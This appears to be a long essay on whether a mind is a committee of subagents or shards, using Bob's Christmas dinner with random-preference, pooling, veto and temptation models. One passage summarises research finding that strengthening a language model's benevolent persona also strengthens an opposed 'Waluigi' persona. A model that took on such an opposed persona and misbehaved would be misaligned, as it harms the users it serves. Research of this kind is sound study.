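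If the weights are chances of control, Bob draws one tendency and it settles the dinner. Tendencies below 0.3 lead him to eat the chicken, those above 0.7 lead him to refuse everything, and those in between lead him to the potatoes. Before the potatoes appeared, the three Bobs below all refused the chicken about 40% of the time. Now they come apart (the figures are rounded):

| Bob's tendencies | Eats the chicken | Takes the potatoes | Refuses both |
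|---|---|---|---|
| Two fixed subagents, at 0 and 1 | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Two narrow peaks, around 0.2 and 0.8 | 50% | 16% | 34% |
| One broad hump, around 0.45 | 23% | 67% | 11% |

If the weights are shares of influence, all the tendencies affect the choice at every dinner. The simplest way to combine them is to average their utilities. The average position is 0.4 for the Bob with fixed subagents, 0.44 for the one with two peaks and 0.45 for the one with a hump, so eating the chicken scores between 0.55 and 0.6. All three Bobs take the potatoes when there are any and eat the chicken when there are none.

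The shape of the distribution no longer matters, because an average of utility functions is itself a utility function, and Bob behaves exactly like a single agent. A defender of this reading who wants Bob's choices to reflect the division needs a different way to pool the tendencies. He also needs a common unit of utility, because doubling all of one tendency's utilities doubles its effect on the average. The doubling makes no difference if Bob draws one tendency at a time, since it doesn't change which option that tendency ranks first.

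If the weights express uncertainty, Bob has one set of values but doesn't know exactly what it is. If he maximizes expected utility, he still averages and chooses the same dishes as before, but he could now benefit from learning his true position. In a year without potatoes, the Bob with two peaks can expect a utility of 0.56 from acting on his best guess. If he learned his position before dinner, he could expect about 0.8, a gain of 0.24. The Bob with one peak would gain only about 0.11, because he is probably near the middle, where a wrong guess loses little utility. If the weights are shares of influence, Bob has no true position to discover, so soul-searching might change his weights but couldn't make them more accurate.

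Pope's wording fits all three readings. He describes the values that people find by introspection as samples from the distribution, describes behaviour as a consensus, and expects AI systems to be uncertain about their own values. All of this could be true of one mind, but describing that mind would take more than one distribution. For example, Bob could be 90% sure that his veganism represents what he really values and still eat the chicken at six Christmases out of ten.

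The readings can also apply at different stages of one decision. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope distinguished values that affect which plans occur to people from values that affect how they rank the plans they have thought of. People who imagine rescuing someone's mother from a burning building think first of a fire crew, and hardly ever of an explosion that throws her body clear. So chance might determine whether a compromise dish occurs to Bob, while what he thinks of it might depend on all his tendencies together.

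### Drawing a ranking at random

Economists have worked out the chance-of-control reading in some detail, and it is now known as the random preference model. *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories* (Loomes and Sugden, 1995) offered it as an alternative to two then-recent theories that treated inconsistent choices as errors.

In *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, Braga sets out the model formally. A person has a fixed probability distribution over complete, transitive rankings of the options. For each choice, he draws one ranking and takes the highest-ranked option available, picking at random if several tie. The probability that he chooses X over Y is therefore the total probability of the rankings that put X above Y, plus half the probability of those that rank them equally.

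In the error theories, by contrast, a person has one true ranking and sometimes fails to follow it. He might have the same chance of error in every choice, or random noise might affect how he compares two options, so that he errs less often when one is much better. These theories and the random preference model predict different choices when all of a person's rankings agree. All of Bob's rankings put the nut roast above the chicken, so in the random preference model he never chooses the chicken over the nut roast. If his inconsistency comes from errors, he will occasionally do so.

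Loomes and Sugden (1998), in *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, ran this kind of test with gambles, giving people each decision twice. In some problems, one gamble was worse by any reasonable standard. The theory with a constant chance of error generally did badly, and the one with noisy comparisons predicted that people would choose the worse gamble more often than they did. The random preference model couldn't explain why they ever chose it. An obvious remedy is to combine random preferences with occasional lapses. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, compared several combined models on two groups of 46 people, each of whom made 90 choices. A model with random preferences and occasional lapses fitted best.

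These results are decent evidence that people's preferences between gambles vary from one choice to the next. They are weaker evidence for Pope's picture, because a short list of rankings could produce the same variation and a changing appetite for risk is very different from a conflict between animals and family.

A good fit to the data isn't always convincing either. Many people will choose a 97% chance of £8 over a 31% chance of £32 and yet put a higher price on the riskier bet. Far fewer make the opposite mistake. Braga found that some distributions over rankings reproduce this asymmetry, but considered them hard to justify. These distributions also couldn't explain why, in some experiments, the two mistakes became about equally common after people repeated the task and received feedback.

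There are limits to what a distribution can fit, though, and Gul and Pesendorfer (2006), in *Random Expected Utility*, identified them exactly. They proved that choices among lotteries can come from a distribution over utility functions if and only if the choices meet four conditions:

- Adding an option never makes an existing option more likely. If the arrival of the potatoes made Bob refuse everything more often, no distribution would fit him.
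- A person never chooses a lottery that only mixes other options on the menu. Bob can't prefer to let a coin decide between eating and refusing, because whichever tendency he draws will favour one of those over the coin.
- Mixing every option with the same lottery, in the same proportion, leaves the probabilities alone. A 10% chance that the oven catches fire and ruins every dish shouldn't affect what Bob asks for.
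- Small changes in how the lotteries are mixed cause only small changes in the probabilities.

People sometimes toss a coin to make a hard decision, and when they intend to abide by the result, they violate the second condition. So the model could be wrong about Bob, which is a strength because it means the model can be tested.

It would lose that advantage if his distribution could change with every context. Shards do respond to context, but if each new menu counted as a new context with its own distribution, any pattern of choices would fit. A committee of subagents with hidden state can have the same problem. To avoid it, a shard theorist has to say beforehand which features of a situation alter the weights. His mother's presence plausibly alters them, but the presence of a dish of potatoes probably shouldn't.

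The random preference model also depends on resampling, or drawing a new ranking for every choice. This lets it describe the smoker who keeps quitting and restarting, which a committee with fixed vetoes can't do. But if he resampled at every choice, he would change his mind from one cigarette to the next. He seems instead to keep each ranking for months, and the model doesn't explain how long a ranking should last.

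## What makes a part an agent

The smoker's wish to quit may last for months, during which he has urges to smoke that last a few minutes. A committee could include the wish and each urge as members, or only the wish. To choose, we have to know whether a process does enough to count as an agent and is separate enough from the rest of the mind to count as a part.

### Four candidates

Some definitions of agency are much stricter than others. *Math for AI safety* (2026) treats agency as a matter of degree, from a thermostat that pursues a temperature, to a chess engine that plans many moves ahead to reach checkmate, to a human who chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. Some AI researchers count even the thermostat as an agent. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reserves the word for systems that can model the world, compare the consequences of different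 actions and select the action that best advances their goals.

On a strict definition, a subagent needs a goal, a model of the world and the ability to plan. We might also require that it have interests, meaning that things can go better or worse for it.

Like a thermostat, thirst has a goal of a sort, since it grows when the body is short of water and fades after a drink. But *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also requires an agent to represent how its actions lead to outcomes and to adapt. A sailor who drinks seawater gets thirstier, and his thirst then pushes him to drink more. He can stop himself because he knows seawater will make him thirstier, but that knowledge isn't part of his thirst.

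A habit is even less like an agent. Suppose Bob always takes his oat milk from the same spot in the supermarket. If the staff put cow's milk there one week, he may well buy it. His habit depends on the spot, not on what happens to cows, so it doesn't even have the goal it usually serves. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) excludes purely reactive systems, which rules out the habit and probably the thirst, though both are still agentic processes.

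Bob's wish to be a good son is a much stronger candidate. If his mother told him that she hated watching him force down her chicken, the same wish would lead him to refuse it. It can also lead him to plan ahead, for example by phoning a week before Christmas, and it seems to persist when he acts on a different wish instead. The essay *managed vs unmanaged agency* contrasts this with someone who wants caffeine and sets off to make coffee. If the coffee machine is broken, he can make tea, and he doesn't want the coffee-making process to keep pushing him to go to the coffee shop. Bob's plan to buy his mother flowers is similar, because he will happily buy chocolates if the florist is shut, but he can't drop his wish to please her so easily.

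However, Bob himself remembers what his mother likes and works out when to phone her. He uses the same memory and reasoning when he acts on his veganism. If a subagent needs its own world model and planner, Bob's wish to be a good son is not a subagent.

A persona, a character that a language model plays, raises the same problem. A model playing a rude butler can pursue the butler's goals through a long conversation, but the butler's knowledge of wine and ability to plan a dinner belong to the network. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) notes that a language model may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which would be evidence against its having genuine beliefs and desires. The butler may be more consistent than the model, because he exists only under one kind of prompt. That would strengthen the case for treating the persona as an agent, at least while the conversation lasts.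 It is more doubtful that he has interests, since a character can complain of being overworked without anything going badly for anyone.

### One planner with many goals

Sceptics take the shared planner as a reason to drop subagents. One reader of Kulveit's dialogue on hierarchical agency objected that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. The reader added that the idea is of little use and has always been more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists.

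The usual argument for this view is that people can do serious planning for only one goal at a time. While Bob is working out what to tell his mother, no other part of him is working out how to enjoy the chicken without guilt. Many goals may compete for his attention at once, but they do so through simple pulls and aversions that he has learned from past rewards. On this account, Bob is one agent whose current goal keeps changing.

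Suppose a man who is trying to save money orders a pizza very quickly, before he can think about the price. This looks like a pizza-loving subagent outwitting a thrifty one, but a sceptic would say that he has learned to dislike thinking about the price because doing so has often left him without a pizza. That explanation doesn't require any part of him to form a plan, and it works well for one hurried order. It is less convincing for a man who has left his bank statements unopened for years, changes the subject when his wife mentions money, and sees less and less of his frugal friends. Separate associations could produce all of that behaviour too, but the more varied and well coordinated it is, the more useful it becomes to say that part of him is avoiding the truth.

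The sceptics are probably right that few parts of a person can plan without using the whole person's abilities. That wouldn't make the parts' goals any less distinct, just as two clients' conflicting interests stay distinct when one accountant plans for both. But this comparison gives only limited support to the defender of subagents, because clients exist even when the accountant isn't working for them, whereas Bob's veganism may amount to a few associations when he isn't thinking about animals.

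### Agents as probability distributions

Another, much simpler definition of an agent doesn't mention planning. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo define an agent as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes. They take the idea from active inference, a theory that treats predictions as goals, much as Kulveit's model of the brain does. For example, an agent that likes cats assigns a high probability to seeing itself stroke one.

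The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. A certain outcome has a utility of 0, and less likely outcomes have lower utilities. Lee, Kondor and Ngo chose this measure because language models are trained to maximize the log-probability of their training text.

This definition merges what an agent expects with what it wants. Bob may be certain that it will rain at Christmas without wanting it to. Even when *Math for AI safety* describes agents as active predictors, it gives each agent a model of the world and a separate distribution for its goals. So it is safer to read the distributions below as goals than as forecasts.

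Pooling combines several distributions into one. Each member *i* has a distribution P*ᵢ* and a weight β*ᵢ*, and the weights add up to one. The linear pool is a weighted average:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted product:

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ ÷ Z

Here Z is the sum of these products over all outcomes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Linear pooling is equivalent to picking one member at random and letting it decide, as when a single random tendency settled Bob's dinner. Logarithmic pooling is equivalent to averaging the members' utilities and converting the result back into probabilities.

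Suppose Bob has a vegan subagent and a family subagent with equal weights, and three things can happen at dinner:

| | Has the nut roast | Refuses the chicken | Eats the chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan subagent | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| Family subagent | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 93.75% | 3.125% | 3.125% |

For the logarithmic pool, we take the square root of each product. Refusing gets √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03, eating gets the same, and the nut roast gets 0.9. These add up to 0.96, so we divide each by 0.96.

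If one member of a logarithmic pool gives an outcome zero probability, it vetoes that outcome, however much the other members like it. A member that gives the outcome 1% has a partial veto, which is why Bob eats the chicken less often under this pool than under the linear one. Partial vetoes are an improvement on the all-or-nothing vetoes of the unanimity committee.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo say that a member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own. With natural logarithms, the vegan and family subagents each have an expected utility of −0.358 under their own distributions, −0.318 in the logarithmic pool and −0.445 in the linear pool. Both therefore benefit from logarithmic pooling but are harmed by linear pooling.

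Linear pooling provably cannot benefit some members without harming others. A mixture of different distributions is always more spread out than its members are on average, so members more often get outcomes they consider unlikely. Logarithmic pooling can make every member strictly better off, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With only two, such as Bob eating or refusing, the pooled probability lies somewhere between the two members' own. Both members lose if they favour opposite outcomes, and if they favour the same one, the member with the stronger preference loses because the other dilutes it.

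These gains are a little less impressive than they sound. The vegan subagent would do even better, at −0.105, if Bob always had the nut roast. Pooling helps both subagents mainly by making Bob more decisive about a dish they already agreed on.

Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove that, under certain conditions, strengthening a language model's benevolent persona ("Luigi") while keeping its overall behaviour nearly unchanged must also strengthen an opposed persona ("Waluigi"). They also prove that, to a first approximation, eliciting the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces misbehaviour more than strengthening the benevolent one alone. They caution that these personas are components of a probability model and need not be interpretable or identifiable as circuits in a trained network.

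### Too many ways to divide Bob

Most language models end with a layer that scores every possible next word, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. Writing each score as a sum is equivalent to splitting the model into logarithmically pooled agents. The theory therefore applies widely, but it gives no way to count the agents, because a score can be split into any number of terms. A score of 6 could be 2 plus 4, 9 minus 3, or the sum of fifty other numbers.

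Lee, Kondor and Ngo prove in Theorem 11 that any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of subagents, from two upwards. The weights can be anything, as long as at least two are above zero. For any such choice, there are subagent distributions that pool to the original agent's distribution and all differ from it and from one another.

Consider a less decided Bob, who has the nut roast at half of his dinners, refuses the chicken at a quarter and eats it at a quarter. Each row below gives two subagents that produce him exactly, apart from rounding, when they have equal weights. The percentages are for the nut roast, refusing and eating, in that order:

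| Pair | One subagent | The other subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Vegan and family | 44, 44, 11 | 44, 11, 44 |
| Chicken-hater and chicken-lover | 78, 20, 2 | 10, 10, 80 |
| Nut-roast lover and nut-roast hater | 90, 5, 5 | 10, 45, 45 |

We can put any subagent in the right-hand column of this table, provided that it rules nothing out. To find the partner that compensates for it, we square each of Bob's probabilities, divide by the chosen subagent's, and rescale the results so that they add up to one. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also show that we can fix several subagents in advance and still complete the set, so a therapist who was sure that Bob contained a nut-roast hater, a glutton and a saint could always include all three.

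Subagents can themselves have subagents. By Lemma 13, if we replace a member with several others that pool to it, and divide its weight among them in the right proportions, the group's distribution doesn't change. We could therefore keep splitting Bob indefinitely without affecting what he has for dinner.

The way we split an agent does affect who benefits. The first Bob's vegan subagent gained from pooling, but we can split that subagent into two equal halves that both lose. One is a martyr, who would refuse the chicken 82% of the time and take the nut roast only 9% of the time. The other is an enthusiast, who would take the nut roast 99.9% of the time. Pooling the two gives exactly the original vegan subagent, so Bob behaves as before. The martyr loses 1.73 from belonging to Bob and the enthusiast loses 0.49, although the subagent they make up still gains 0.04. Theorem 14 establishes more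 generally that a subagent's gain need not extend to its parts. If having interests is part of what makes something a subagent, we can't infer those interests from Bob's behaviour, because they depend on how we divide him.

A whole can also fail to be an agent even when its parts are agents. In another comment on Kulveit's dialogue, a reader proposed crediting an agent with intent only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make its decision the uniquely best one. Two players who each toss a coin can pass this test individually if each believes that the other's move depends on his own. They fail it as a pair because their tosses only mix the four possible results, and no goal could make that mixture better than every one of those results.

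A decomposition always exists, so finding one is no evidence that a mind has real parts. The same problem arose when Pope redrew the boundaries between a network's layers, and it applies however many subagents the decomposition has.

### Evidence for one division over another

One way to narrow the choice is to accept only divisions in which every member benefits. This rules out all three rows in the table of pairs, including the vegan and family row, because none of the six subagents benefits from belonging to Bob. Lee, Kondor and Ngo also prove that some sets of agents can't all benefit under any weights. But the condition never leaves just one division. If every member of a group benefits, we can slightly raise one member's taste for refusing and lower another's to compensate. The pool stays the same and, if the change is small enough, everyone still benefits.

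It is also an odd test of whether a part is real, because parts of a person might make one another miserable for decades, and people usually start talking about their parts when that happens.

Stability over time is a more promising criterion. Lee, Kondor and Ngo analyse an agent at a single moment, and their theorem allows a completely different set of subagents at the next one. A real subagent should recur with much the same goals in different situations, such as at Easter, in restaurants and on the phone. The subagent paired with it has to recur too, because we can always make one subagent recur by choosing a partner that compensates for it on each occasion. Describing the pair should also be simpler than describing Bob's behaviour without them.

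Learning histories can help rule out absurd divisions. Bob can probably trace his wish to please his mother to years of praise and disappointment, and his veganism to something he read at university. If nothing in his life taught him to avoid nut roast, we have little reason to believe in the part that hates nut roast. As with Pope's layers, though, a separate history doesn't make a part an agent.

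The best evidence would come from disabling one part, as with the pizza eater's pepperoni member. The three pairs predict exactly the same dinners, but different results if the subagent on the right stopped working. Bob would then refuse the chicken 44% of the time if he consisted of a vegan and a family subagent, 20% if he consisted of a chicken-hater and a chicken-lover, and 5% if the parts were about nut roast. The experimenter would still need a way to find the part without assuming the answer. Being separately removable also isn't enough to make a part an agent, since a surgeon can remove an appendix without disturbing the other organs.

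### Minds without a number

All these tests assume there is a right number of parts. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) argue in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* that even the number of whole minds in a system can be indeterminate.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine a computer called Aleph in orbit around a planet, with two hundred humanoid robots on the ground. If Aleph does all the thinking and the robots only send it pictures, there is one mind. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph only passes on their messages, there are two hundred. If Aleph and the robots all think for themselves and exchange messages that carry little information, there are 201. If the connections then gradually become faster and richer, until it hardly matters whether a given piece of thinking happens in a robot or in orbit, there is one mind again. Schwitzgebel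 and Nelson think it would be surprising if one small increase in connection turned 201 minds into one, so there should be cases in between with no definite number of minds.

In such a case, a robot might plan to pick one flower while Aleph plans for it to pick another. If the robot's plan has a strength of 3.4 and Aleph's has 2.6, the robot's plan wins, and it would also have won if the two plans had swapped starting places. We would call this conflict indecision if it occurred within one mind and disagreement if it occurred between two, and here there may be no fact about which it is.

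Someone could reply that the system might change suddenly at some point, as water does when it freezes. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen, but see no reason why it should happen in every such system, or at exactly the point where the number of minds changes. An opponent could also insist that consciousness has no borderline cases, so there either is or isn't something it is like to be a particular robot. They answer that a tiny change in the wiring could then merge 201 streams of experience into one while the robots went on saying and doing almost exactly the same things. They find this hard to believe, and so will most people who share their starting assumption that consciousness depends on how a system processes information. Someone who rejects that assumption may accept the sudden merger.

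The argument is stronger for subagents, because it doesn't require Bob's veganism to have experiences of its own. We can start with two subagents that each have their own knowledge and plans, and let them share a little more at a time until there is one agent with mixed feelings. A sharp boundary somewhere in that process would be just as surprising.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson suggest that people with split brains, and twins who share parts of their brains, may be real cases without a whole number of minds. They add, more tentatively, that ordinary minds might be a little like this too. Bob is clearly one person, because his veganism and his family feeling share a body, a memory and probably a planner, but the number of his subagents could still be indeterminate. If he is somewhere in the middle of the scale, "two subagents" and "one agent with mixed feelings" could describe him equally accurately.

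## What choices can reveal about the number of parts

Even if Bob has a definite number of subagents, an observer who only watches him eat may not be able to tell how many. His choices between dishes reveal the least. His choices between lotteries reveal more, and so do his decisions in advance about which dishes will be on the table.

### Choosing between dishes

Suppose Bob's mother only offers dishes from a fixed list of n dishes, and one randomly drawn tendency settles each dinner, as in the random preference model. There may be infinitely many tendencies, each with its own utility function. But as long as no dishes tie, what a tendency picks from a menu depends only on how it ranks the dishes. We can therefore group the tendencies by ranking and replace each group with a single self that has the same ranking and the group's total weight. Bob's choice frequencies stay the same on every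 menu. There are n! ways to rank n dishes (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), so at most n! selves can replace the infinitely many tendencies.

If each tendency's utilities for three dishes are independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, each of the six possible rankings has a probability of 1/6. Six equally weighted selves, one for each ranking, would behave identically, choosing any given dish a third of the time from all three and half the time from a pair that includes it. So would a different continuum, in which the utilities were drawn independently from the same bell curve.

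The Bob with one broad hump of tendencies seemed easy to recognise by how often he took the potatoes in gravy. But a Bob with four subagents can match him on every menu of these three options:

| Subagent's ranking, best first | Weight (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Eat the chicken, potatoes, refuse both | 23% |
| Potatoes, eat the chicken, refuse both | 37% |
| Potatoes, refuse both, eat the chicken | 30% |
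| Refuse both, potatoes, eat the chicken | 11% |

Lists like this can get very long, since ten dishes can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways. But Bob's choice frequencies over ten dishes amount to only 4,097 independent numbers, so by Carathéodory's theorem about mixtures, he never needs more than 4,098 selves. That is still far more than people have in mind when they talk about their parts.

A defender of the continuous model can add that the list explains Bob's choices only after the fact. The hump has two adjustable numbers, its centre and its spread, and they determine what Bob will do in a year when refusing would hurt his mother 50% more. The four subagents are rankings of three options, so they don't predict what he will do that year. We could lengthen the list to cover it, but only after seeing what he did. If the hump's predictions come true, that is a good reason to prefer it to the list,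 but not a reason to think that Bob contains a continuum, because a few subagents with definite positions on the line would also make predictions.

Some patterns of choice rule out both finite and continuous models in which selves with different rankings take turns deciding. McFadden and Richter found an axiom that holds for choice frequencies over a finite set of options if and only if some distribution over rankings could produce them. *Revealed Stochastic Preference* (2018) proves this. For example, suppose Bob chooses the nut roast over the potatoes 80% of the time, the potatoes over the chicken 80% of the time, and the chicken over the nut roast 80% of the time. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of those three choices, so under any distribution over rankings their frequencies add up to at most 200%, but Bob's add up to 240%. No finite or continuous distribution over rankings can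 therefore produce his choices, though subagents that vote by majority might.

### Different selves, same dinners

When one list fits, others may fit equally well. Let *a* be the nut roast, *b* a lentil pie, *c* refusing the chicken and *d* eating it. Suppose one version of Bob ranks them abcd half the time and badc the other half, while another ranks them abdc half the time and bacd the other half. Both versions would choose each option equally often from any given menu.

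The two Bobs choose identically from every menu. If the nut roast and the pie are both available, each Bob takes each dish half the time. If only one is available, he always takes it. If only the chicken is available, he refuses it half the time. But the two Bobs have no self in common. In the first Bob, the self that prefers nut roast to pie refuses chicken, while in the second, the self with that preference eats chicken.

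The example comes from Peter Fishburn's 1998 work. Caradonna and Turansick (2026), in *Identification in Stochastic Choice*, explain that choice frequencies show how often Bob has each preference but not, in general, which preferences go together. The frequencies can leave this open only when there are at least four options. With three, they determine the weight on every ranking, so the tendencies produced by independent uniform utilities require all six selves.

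Even the number of selves can be uncertain. Caradonna and Turansick imagine voters who rank four transport policies in the same four ways, with a quarter holding abcd, a quarter badc, three eighths abdc and an eighth bacd. The suburban commuters, who hold abdc, could make up anything from a quarter to five eighths of the population without changing the result of a vote on any set of policies. There are three kinds of voter if their share is a quarter, two if it is five eighths, and four if it is anything in between. Bob could likewise have two, three or four selves.

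Caradonna and Turansick prove that two distributions over rankings produce the same choice frequencies exactly when a series of swaps turns one into the other. A swap starts with two rankings that have the same options at the top, though not in the same order. It moves equal weight from each to the two rankings formed by exchanging their lower parts. For example, exchanging the lower parts of abcd and badc gives abdc and bacd.

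We could avoid the problem by deciding in advance which selves Bob might have, but we would have to exclude nearly all of them. Chambers and Turansick (2024) prove that if choice frequencies are to determine the weights of a model's rankings, the proportion of rankings the model can allow falls rapidly towards zero as the number of options grows. Some interesting lists still meet this condition, including one that contains the rankings behind the voting cycle, such as ABC, BCA and CAB.

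Observing Bob's choices in pairs would also help. If he keeps the same ranking all evening, his mother can offer him nut roast or pie as a starter and ask about the chicken afterwards. After choosing the nut roast, the first Bob always refuses the chicken and the second always eats it. But if he draws a new ranking for every choice, she learns nothing from the pairs, and it isn't clear that "which preferences go together" means very much for him.

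### Counting selves with lotteries

Choices between lotteries show how strongly a self prefers one option to another, as well as which it prefers. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, each self maximises expected utility. *Identifying Restrictions on the Random Utility Model* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2024) notes that this removes the ambiguity, so choice frequencies over all possible lotteries determine the distribution of selves.

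Suppose each of a pizza eater's selves assigns a utility of 1 to a pizza with both toppings, 0 to plain cheese, and something in between to pepperoni. We offer him either a pepperoni pizza or a ticket that wins both toppings with probability *p* and plain cheese otherwise. A self that values pepperoni at 0.6 takes the ticket when *p* is above 0.6. As we gradually raise *p* from 0 to 1, the rate at which he takes the ticket will rise in three steps if he has three selves that value pepperoni differently, or along a slope if he has a smooth continuum of selves.

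In practice the steps are easy to miss. With twenty equally weighted selves at even intervals, the staircase can stay within 2.5 percentage points of a straight line. To get a standard error of half that, we would have to offer him the same choice about 1,600 times at a single value of *p*, and his appetite would probably change before we finished. We can also test only finitely many values, so some finite list will always fit the results. If the list had to grow every time we tested values in between, that would count in favour of a continuum.

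### Vetoes over lotteries

Selves that share power through vetoes don't take turns, so they produce gaps in preferences instead of varying choice frequencies. Wentworth left open whether his theorem about such committees extends to uncertain outcomes, but economists had already answered that question for lotteries with known odds.

As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, report, Shapley and Baucells (1998) and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) dropped completeness from the standard axioms of expected utility and kept the rest. Preferences must still be transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change how they compare. Preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes meet these conditions if and only if there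 is a set *U* of utility functions such that:

lottery P is at least as good as lottery Q exactly when E_P[u] ≥ E_Q[u] for every u in U

Here E_P[u] is the expected utility of P according to *u*. The person behaves like a committee that decides by unanimity and whose members each maximise expected utility.

This doesn't show that the members exist. Leonetti's *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* (2022) describes the set as a unanimous group of complete preferences, but also as one person who is unsure what his future tastes will be. Danan's *Partial Utilitarianism* (2022) lists both unsure tastes and multiple selves as sources of gaps in preferences, and adds that an outsider may have incomplete information about someone's preferences.

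Choices don't fully determine the set. They stay the same if a member's unit or zero point changes, or if the set gains a member whose utilities are an average of other members' utilities, because the new member will never object to a change that those others all accept. So a continuum of members can be equivalent to two. If every tendency between 0.2 and 0.8 on Bob's line had a veto, he would behave as if only the two at the ends did, since all the others are averages of them. Only the members at the corners of the set affect choices, and a set with a curved edge has infinitely many corners.

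### The circular cone

It takes only four outcomes to produce a curved edge. Suppose Bob's dinner is a lottery between nut roast, curry, stew and nothing. Every member of his committee gives the nut roast a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. They disagree about the curry and the stew, whose utilities we can call *s* and *t*, and there is one member for every pair of values with s² + t² ≤ 1. Plotted on a graph, the members fill a disc. (This simplifies an example in an appendix by Danan and colleagues.)

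Now someone proposes a change to the lottery. It adds *x* to the chance of nut roast, *y* to the chance of curry and *z* to the chance of stew, and takes the total from the chance of nothing. A member's expected utility changes by x + sy + tz. The member who likes the change least is on the edge of the disc, directly opposite the direction of (y, z), and for that member the change is worth x − √(y² + z²). The committee therefore accepts the change exactly when

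x ≥ √(y² + z²)

For instance, if the chance of curry goes up by three percentage points and the chance of stew by four, the chance of nut roast has to go up by at least five. If it goes up by less, the member with s = −0.6 and t = −0.8 will object. For a given *x*, the acceptable values of *y* and *z* fill a disc of radius *x*, so all the acceptable changes together form a circular cone.

No finite committee behaves this way. Each member on the edge of the disc guards against changes in one particular direction. A change in that direction that offers slightly too little nut roast will upset only that member and its close neighbours. A finite committee has gaps between its members, so it will accept some changes that Bob would refuse.

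They get through only by a small margin, though. If we keep eight members, evenly spaced around the edge, the acceptable changes for a given *x* fill an octagon drawn around the disc, and its corners stick out by about 8% of the radius. With sixteen members, the corners stick out by about 2%. Where Bob insists on five extra percentage points of nut roast, a committee of eight will accept about 4.6 in the worst case, and one of sixteen about 4.9. Doubling the number of members cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

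The example needs at least four outcomes. With three, the possible changes to a lottery all lie in a plane, where a cone is a wedge with two straight edges, and a committee of two or three can always reproduce it. A fourth outcome adds a dimension, so the cone can have a curved surface, which no finite committee can reproduce. In the pizza case without lotteries, by contrast, a finite menu always had finite order dimension.

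So in theory, vetoes over lotteries can distinguish a continuum from every finite list. But *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) shows why no experiment could do this. If all of a person's preferences follow from a finite number of comparisons, the set of utilities representing them is a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. So however many questions Bob answers, his answers will be consistent with some finite committee. Nau's result also covers people who are unsure of the odds, so committee members can differ in their beliefs as well as their tastes.

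A round cone would also be weaker support for Pope's model than it looks, because a member with a veto blocks the same changes whether it has half the weight or a millionth of it. The cone shows which members have any weight, but not where the weight is concentrated, which is where Pope's account locates the shards.

### Choosing the menu in advance

Bob can also reveal something about himself by choosing a menu before dinner. Le Yaouanq describes someone who chooses which dishes will be available on a later date, knowing that she might feel tempted then. Economists have used such choices as evidence of what people expect to want. The approach goes back to David Kreps's work in 1979, and Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini developed it in 2001. A person who is unsure of his future tastes will usually want a longer menu, but he may want a shorter one if he is afraid of temptation.

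Two models of temptation roughly match the two pictures of Bob. In both, *u* measures how good he considers a dish beforehand, and *v* measures how tempting it is at the table.

In the model that Gul and Pesendorfer published in 2001, Bob compromises. He eats whichever dish has the highest u + v, and it costs him effort to pass up anything more tempting. The effort is the difference between the highest *v* on the menu and the *v* of the dish he eats. Before dinner, the menu is therefore worth

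max(u + v) − max v

to him, where each maximum is over the dishes on the menu.

In the other model, which extends an idea of Robert Strotz's from 1955, one of many later selves chooses what Bob eats, without any effort. Each self has a number *k* between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and chooses the dish with the highest v + ku. The self with *k* = 0 cares only about temptation, while the self with *k* = 1 gives full weight to Bob's earlier judgement. The menu's value is the average *u* of the dishes the selves would choose.

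These sound like very different people, but Dekel and Lipman (2012), in *Costly Self-Control and Random Self-Indulgence*, proved that they value every menu equally:

max(u + v) − max v = ∫₀¹ u(the dish with the highest v + ku) dk

To prove this, let M(k) be the highest score v + ku of any dish on the menu, so that M(0) is max v and M(1) is max(u + v). When *k* increases slightly, each dish's score increases by that amount times its *u*, so M(k) rises at a rate equal to the *u* of the highest-scoring dish. M never jumps, because one dish can overtake another only after their scores are equal. Adding up M's rate of increase from k = 0 to k = 1 therefore gives M(1) − M(0), which is the left-hand side.

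Suppose the menu has salad, with u = 4 and v = 0, and cake, with u = 0 and v = 3. The Bob who compromises compares 4 with 3 and eats the salad, but the effort subtracts 3, so the menu is worth 4 − 3 = 1. In the Bob with many selves, self *k* gives the salad a score of 4k and the cake a score of 3, so that self eats salad only if *k* is above 3/4. This Bob eats salad a quarter of the time, and the menu is worth ¼ × 4 = 1.

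Before dinner, nobody can tell the two diners apart by their choices. Each would rather commit to a soup with *u* = 2 than leave the choice open, and each would give up 3 units of utility to have the cake taken off the menu. Adding fruit with *u* = 3 and *v* = 2 raises the menu's value to 2 for both. Their choices differ at the table, where one always eats the fruit and the other eats the fruit two thirds of the time and the cake one third of the time.

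### What menus can count

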